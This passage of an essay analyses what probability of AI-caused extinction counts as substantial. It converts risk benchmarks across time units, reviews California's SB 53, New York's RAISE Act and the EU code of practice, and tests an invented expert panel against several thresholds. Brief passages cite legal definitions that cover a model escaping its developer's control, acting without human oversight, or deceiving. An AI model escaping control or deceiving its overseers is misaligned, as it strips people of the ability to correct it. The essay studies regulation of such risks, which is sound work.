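| British nuclear industry, unacceptable | 1 in 10,000 | Plant-year | Death |
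| British nuclear industry, broadly acceptable | 1 in a million | Plant-year | Death |
| Compton, as Buck reported | 3 in a million | One test | Extinction |
| Price | 1 in 10 million | Flight, applied to AI | Extinction |
| Saunders, probably too high | 1 in 1,000 | One test | Extinction |

Compton, Price and Saunders were asking how much risk to accept, not when a risk starts to need a justification. But a risk that is too high to accept is also high enough to need a justification, so if their figures are right, the threshold for a substantial risk of extinction can't be above them.

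### Per hour, per year and per century

One in a billion looks a million times stricter than 1 in 1,000, but the units in the table differ so much that the comparison means nothing without conversion. If the chance of disaster in each period is *q*, and the periods are independent, the chance of at least one disaster in *n* periods is

$$P = 1-(1-q)^n \approx nq \quad \text{when } nq \text{ is small}$$

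A century has about 877,000 hours, so a machine that ran without a break for that long and only just met the aviation limit would have about a 1 in 1,100 chance of failing catastrophically. This is almost the same as the 0.1% expert's estimate, if the invented panel's estimates are for a century. If a thousand such machines ran independently, the chance that at least one would fail catastrophically would be 58%.

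Over a century, the British nuclear limits become about 1% and 1 in 10,000. Price's benchmark is harder to convert because it isn't clear what in AI corresponds to a flight. If a flight corresponds to the launch of a new model, and companies launch a hundred a year for a century, the benchmark allows a total risk of about 1 in 1,000. If a flight corresponds to the whole development of AI, the benchmark allows a total risk of 1 in 10 million. Aviation can continue despite the three serious accidents a year that this rate implies, but humanity could not recover from extinction.

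Multiplying can also overstate the total. The second shipowner's new design either sinks on its first voyage or is sound, so further voyages by the same ship add no risk. If the danger from AI comes from one mistaken assumption that all models share, a hundred launches may be hardly more dangerous than one. An estimate for AI should therefore state the period it covers and whether the danger recurs.

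### What AI laws say about acceptable risk

California's Senate Bill 53, enacted in September 2025, applies to companies that train the most powerful AI models. Its text, in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with biological, nuclear or similar weapons, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or the model's escape from its developer's or user's control.

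The law doesn't specify how likely a disaster must be before the risk is "material", though it gives exact figures elsewhere. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, places its heaviest duties on developers with revenues above 500 million dollars, and generally gives them 15 days to report a critical safety incident. On risk, large developers must define and publish their own thresholds for deciding whether a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk. From 2027 a state department must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and a frontier developer, but it doesn't have to review the definition of catastrophic risk.

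The missing number could matter in a dispute. The law forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with an exception for reasonable statements made in good faith. Suppose a developer announces that her model poses no material risk. If she privately puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%, whether she has misled anyone depends on what "material" means. If her head of safety has told her it is 20%, the statement is much harder to defend, whatever "material" means.

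New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that legislators rewrote it to follow California's law more closely. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* describes the same central concept of catastrophic risk and the same thresholds for computing power and revenue as in California's law, so the act probably doesn't supply the probability that California left out. The New York State Senate's amending bill repeats California's statement that collective safety depends partly on developers taking care "proportional to the scale of the foreseeable risks". That resembles the principle in *Hall*, but a developer can't calculate anything from it.

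Both laws treat some deception by a model as a critical safety incident. IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)* reports that New York's law requires the deception to demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Applying this condition means comparing two probabilities, but the phrase sets no minimum size for the increase.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to requiring a number. As Ziosi and colleagues describe it, developers must set criteria for acceptable risk and leave a safety margin, in case a model improves after its assessment, tests fail to bring out its full abilities, or someone gets around its safeguards. But the code lets developers express a risk in words, such as "moderate" or "critical", and its example of a numerical estimate is a placeholder, "X-Y%".

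Ziosi and colleagues find that developers mostly rely on capability thresholds, which trigger safeguards when a model can do certain things, and don't state how likely harm is. Many also measure marginal risk, which is the risk a new model adds compared with a baseline such as the company's previous model. Suppose the first model has a 0.1% risk and each later one is 10% riskier than the one before. Each increase looks small, but the twenty-fifth successor has a risk above 1%. Developers could detect this rise with a fixed threshold, but never by comparing each model only with the previous one.

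### Verdicts for the invented panel

Since the laws leave the threshold open, it is worth trying several. The next table compares five ways of getting a single probability from the panel with four thresholds, all for the same period. "Yes" means that the risk is substantial:

| Probability used | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower probability (0.1%) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
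| Median (5%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean of odds (6.1%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Arithmetic mean (23.2%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upper probability (90%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

At the two lowest thresholds, the risk is substantial whichever probability a developer uses. At 1%, it is substantial unless the developer relies on the most optimistic expert, and at 10% the two ways of averaging give different verdicts. Using the whole range instead of a single probability gives a verdict of substantial risk at the two lowest thresholds and an indeterminate verdict at the others.

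Stevens's burden of proof gives the same verdicts as the median. If each expert is equally likely to be right, there is a 60% chance that the risk exceeds 1%, because three of the five say so, but only a 40% chance that it exceeds 10%. A regulator who must show that the risk is *probably* above 10% would fail, although the average estimate is above 20%. The test depends only on how many experts put the risk above the threshold, not on how far above, which is a serious weakness when the harm is extinction.

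The result at a 1% threshold doesn't depend on the expert who gave 90%. Without her, the median is 3%, the geometric mean of odds is 1.9% and the arithmetic mean is 6.5%, all above 1%. At a 10% threshold, the arithmetic mean exceeds the threshold only if her estimate is included.

Real forecasts also fall on either side of a similar threshold. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the median was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. Both medians are far above 1 in 10,000 and below 10%, but a threshold of 1% falls between them.

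Now suppose the most optimistic expert says one in a billion instead of 0.1%:

| Probability used | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower probability (1 in a billion) | No | No | No | No |
| Median (5%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Geometric mean of odds (0.4%) | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Arithmetic mean (23.2%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Upper probability (90%) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

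Three verdicts change. The lower probability now fails at every threshold, so someone who keeps the whole range can't reach a definite verdict anywhere in the table. The geometric mean of odds also falls below 1%, as it does whenever the sceptic's estimate is lower than about 1 in 11 million. For it to fall below 1 in 10,000, her estimate would have to be about 1 in 120 quadrillion, and nobody knows enough about AI to justify such confidence.

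The arithmetic mean stays at 23.2% however much she lowers her estimate. A developer who wanted to reduce the mean would do better to recruit more sceptics. Adding seven experts who each estimate 0.1% would bring it below 10%, but bringing it below 1% would take 124.

### How fast the threshold falls

*Hall* leaves open how fast the threshold should fall as the harm grows. The simplest rule keeps the expected number of deaths constant. If a 1 in 1,000 chance of one death is substantial, as Stevens suggested it might be, the threshold for *N* deaths is

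$$t(N) = \frac{1}{1{,}000\,N}$$

For a risk of 8 billion deaths, the threshold is a probability of 1 in 8 trillion. All five experts' estimates are far above it, and so is the sceptic's estimate of one in a billion. But the rule also covers risks that hardly anyone worries about. Tegmark and Bostrom's upper limit on the danger from particle colliders, one in a trillion per year, is eight times the threshold.

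If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that everyone dies, each person has at least a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying. A worker who faces that risk from benzene can reasonably ask her employer to justify it. She has at least as much reason to ask when 8 billion other people share the risk, even if we give no extra weight to their deaths or the loss of future generations. So if a 1 in 1,000 risk of one death is substantial, the threshold for extinction can be no higher than 1 in 1,000.

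An American's lifetime chance of dying in a road accident is around 1%, and people treat that risk as substantial, meaning that it needs both a justification and precautions. Most Americans accept it because cars are useful, and governments require seat belts, driving tests and speed limits. The 1% and 10% columns therefore look too high for extinction. A threshold of exactly 1 in 1,000 would equal the estimate of the panel's most optimistic expert.

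Pascal's mugging is a harder objection to the rule based on expected deaths. Suppose an unarmed stranger asks for your wallet and says that if you refuse, he will use magic to kill a huge number of people. You are nearly certain that he is lying, so you give his threat a probability of one in a trillion. The formula still counts the risk as substantial if he names more than a billion victims. If you give the threat a lower probability, he can name a larger number.

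One reply is that your credence should fall as the threat grows, because the stranger can just as easily claim a larger number of victims. The economist Robin Hanson has suggested that it should fall roughly in proportion to that number, since very few people can ever be in a position to decide the fate of so many others. The expected number of deaths then stops growing with the size of the threat. Another reply is to limit how much any harm can count. If only people now alive matter, there is a natural limit of about 8 billion deaths. Counting future generations removes that limit, and the threshold could then fall almost to zero.

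Price answers that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This works for the original panel, whose lowest estimate is 0.1%. He adds that any practical response to the mugging has to rely on the expertise of the people raising the alarm. But neither point helps someone who tells a sceptic that even her estimate of one in a billion amounts to eight expected deaths. That argument is much closer to the mugger's, and anyone making it needs some independent reason to trust a figure that small.

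### Ignoring very small risks

A de minimis rule stops the mugger by treating probabilities below some level as zero. Chief Justice Warren Burger endorsed a legal version in the benzene case, writing that OSHA had authority not to regulate "insignificant or *de minimis* risks". He thought perfect safety was impossible and that regulation "must not strangle human activity" in pursuit of it. OSHA already followed such a rule to some extent. It believed no exposure to benzene was safe, but didn't require monitoring or medical examinations below 0.5 parts per million, because the small benefits didn't justify the cost.

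The rule has a strong practical case, since an agency that investigated every conceivable danger would never finish, but choosing the threshold is difficult. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon proposed 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance at the time that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day. He reasoned that because people ignored that chance in their own lives, they could ignore other risks of the same size. But a person's willingness to ignore a small risk to himself doesn't justify imposing it on everyone else. If each of 8 billion people faces a separate one-in-a-million risk of death, about 8,000 of them will die.

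The rule also depends on how people divide up a risk. Suppose a company plans 1,000 training runs, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing extinction. Each run is below Buffon's level, but the whole programme carries a risk of about 1%. If a regulator judges the programme as a whole, companies have an incentive to split it among subsidiaries. She could combine all the companies' runs, but if she goes on to combine unrelated activities, the total risk will eventually be too large to ignore.

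Treating a small probability as zero also makes a pointless risk acceptable. If a button's only effect were a one-in-a-billion chance of killing everyone, pressing it and leaving it alone would be equally acceptable under a strict de minimis rule. Supporters can amend the rule so that tiny probabilities still break ties, which forbids pressing the button for no reason but allows pressing it for a penny. It seems better to use the rule to decide which dangers deserve investigation, not which ones people may create.
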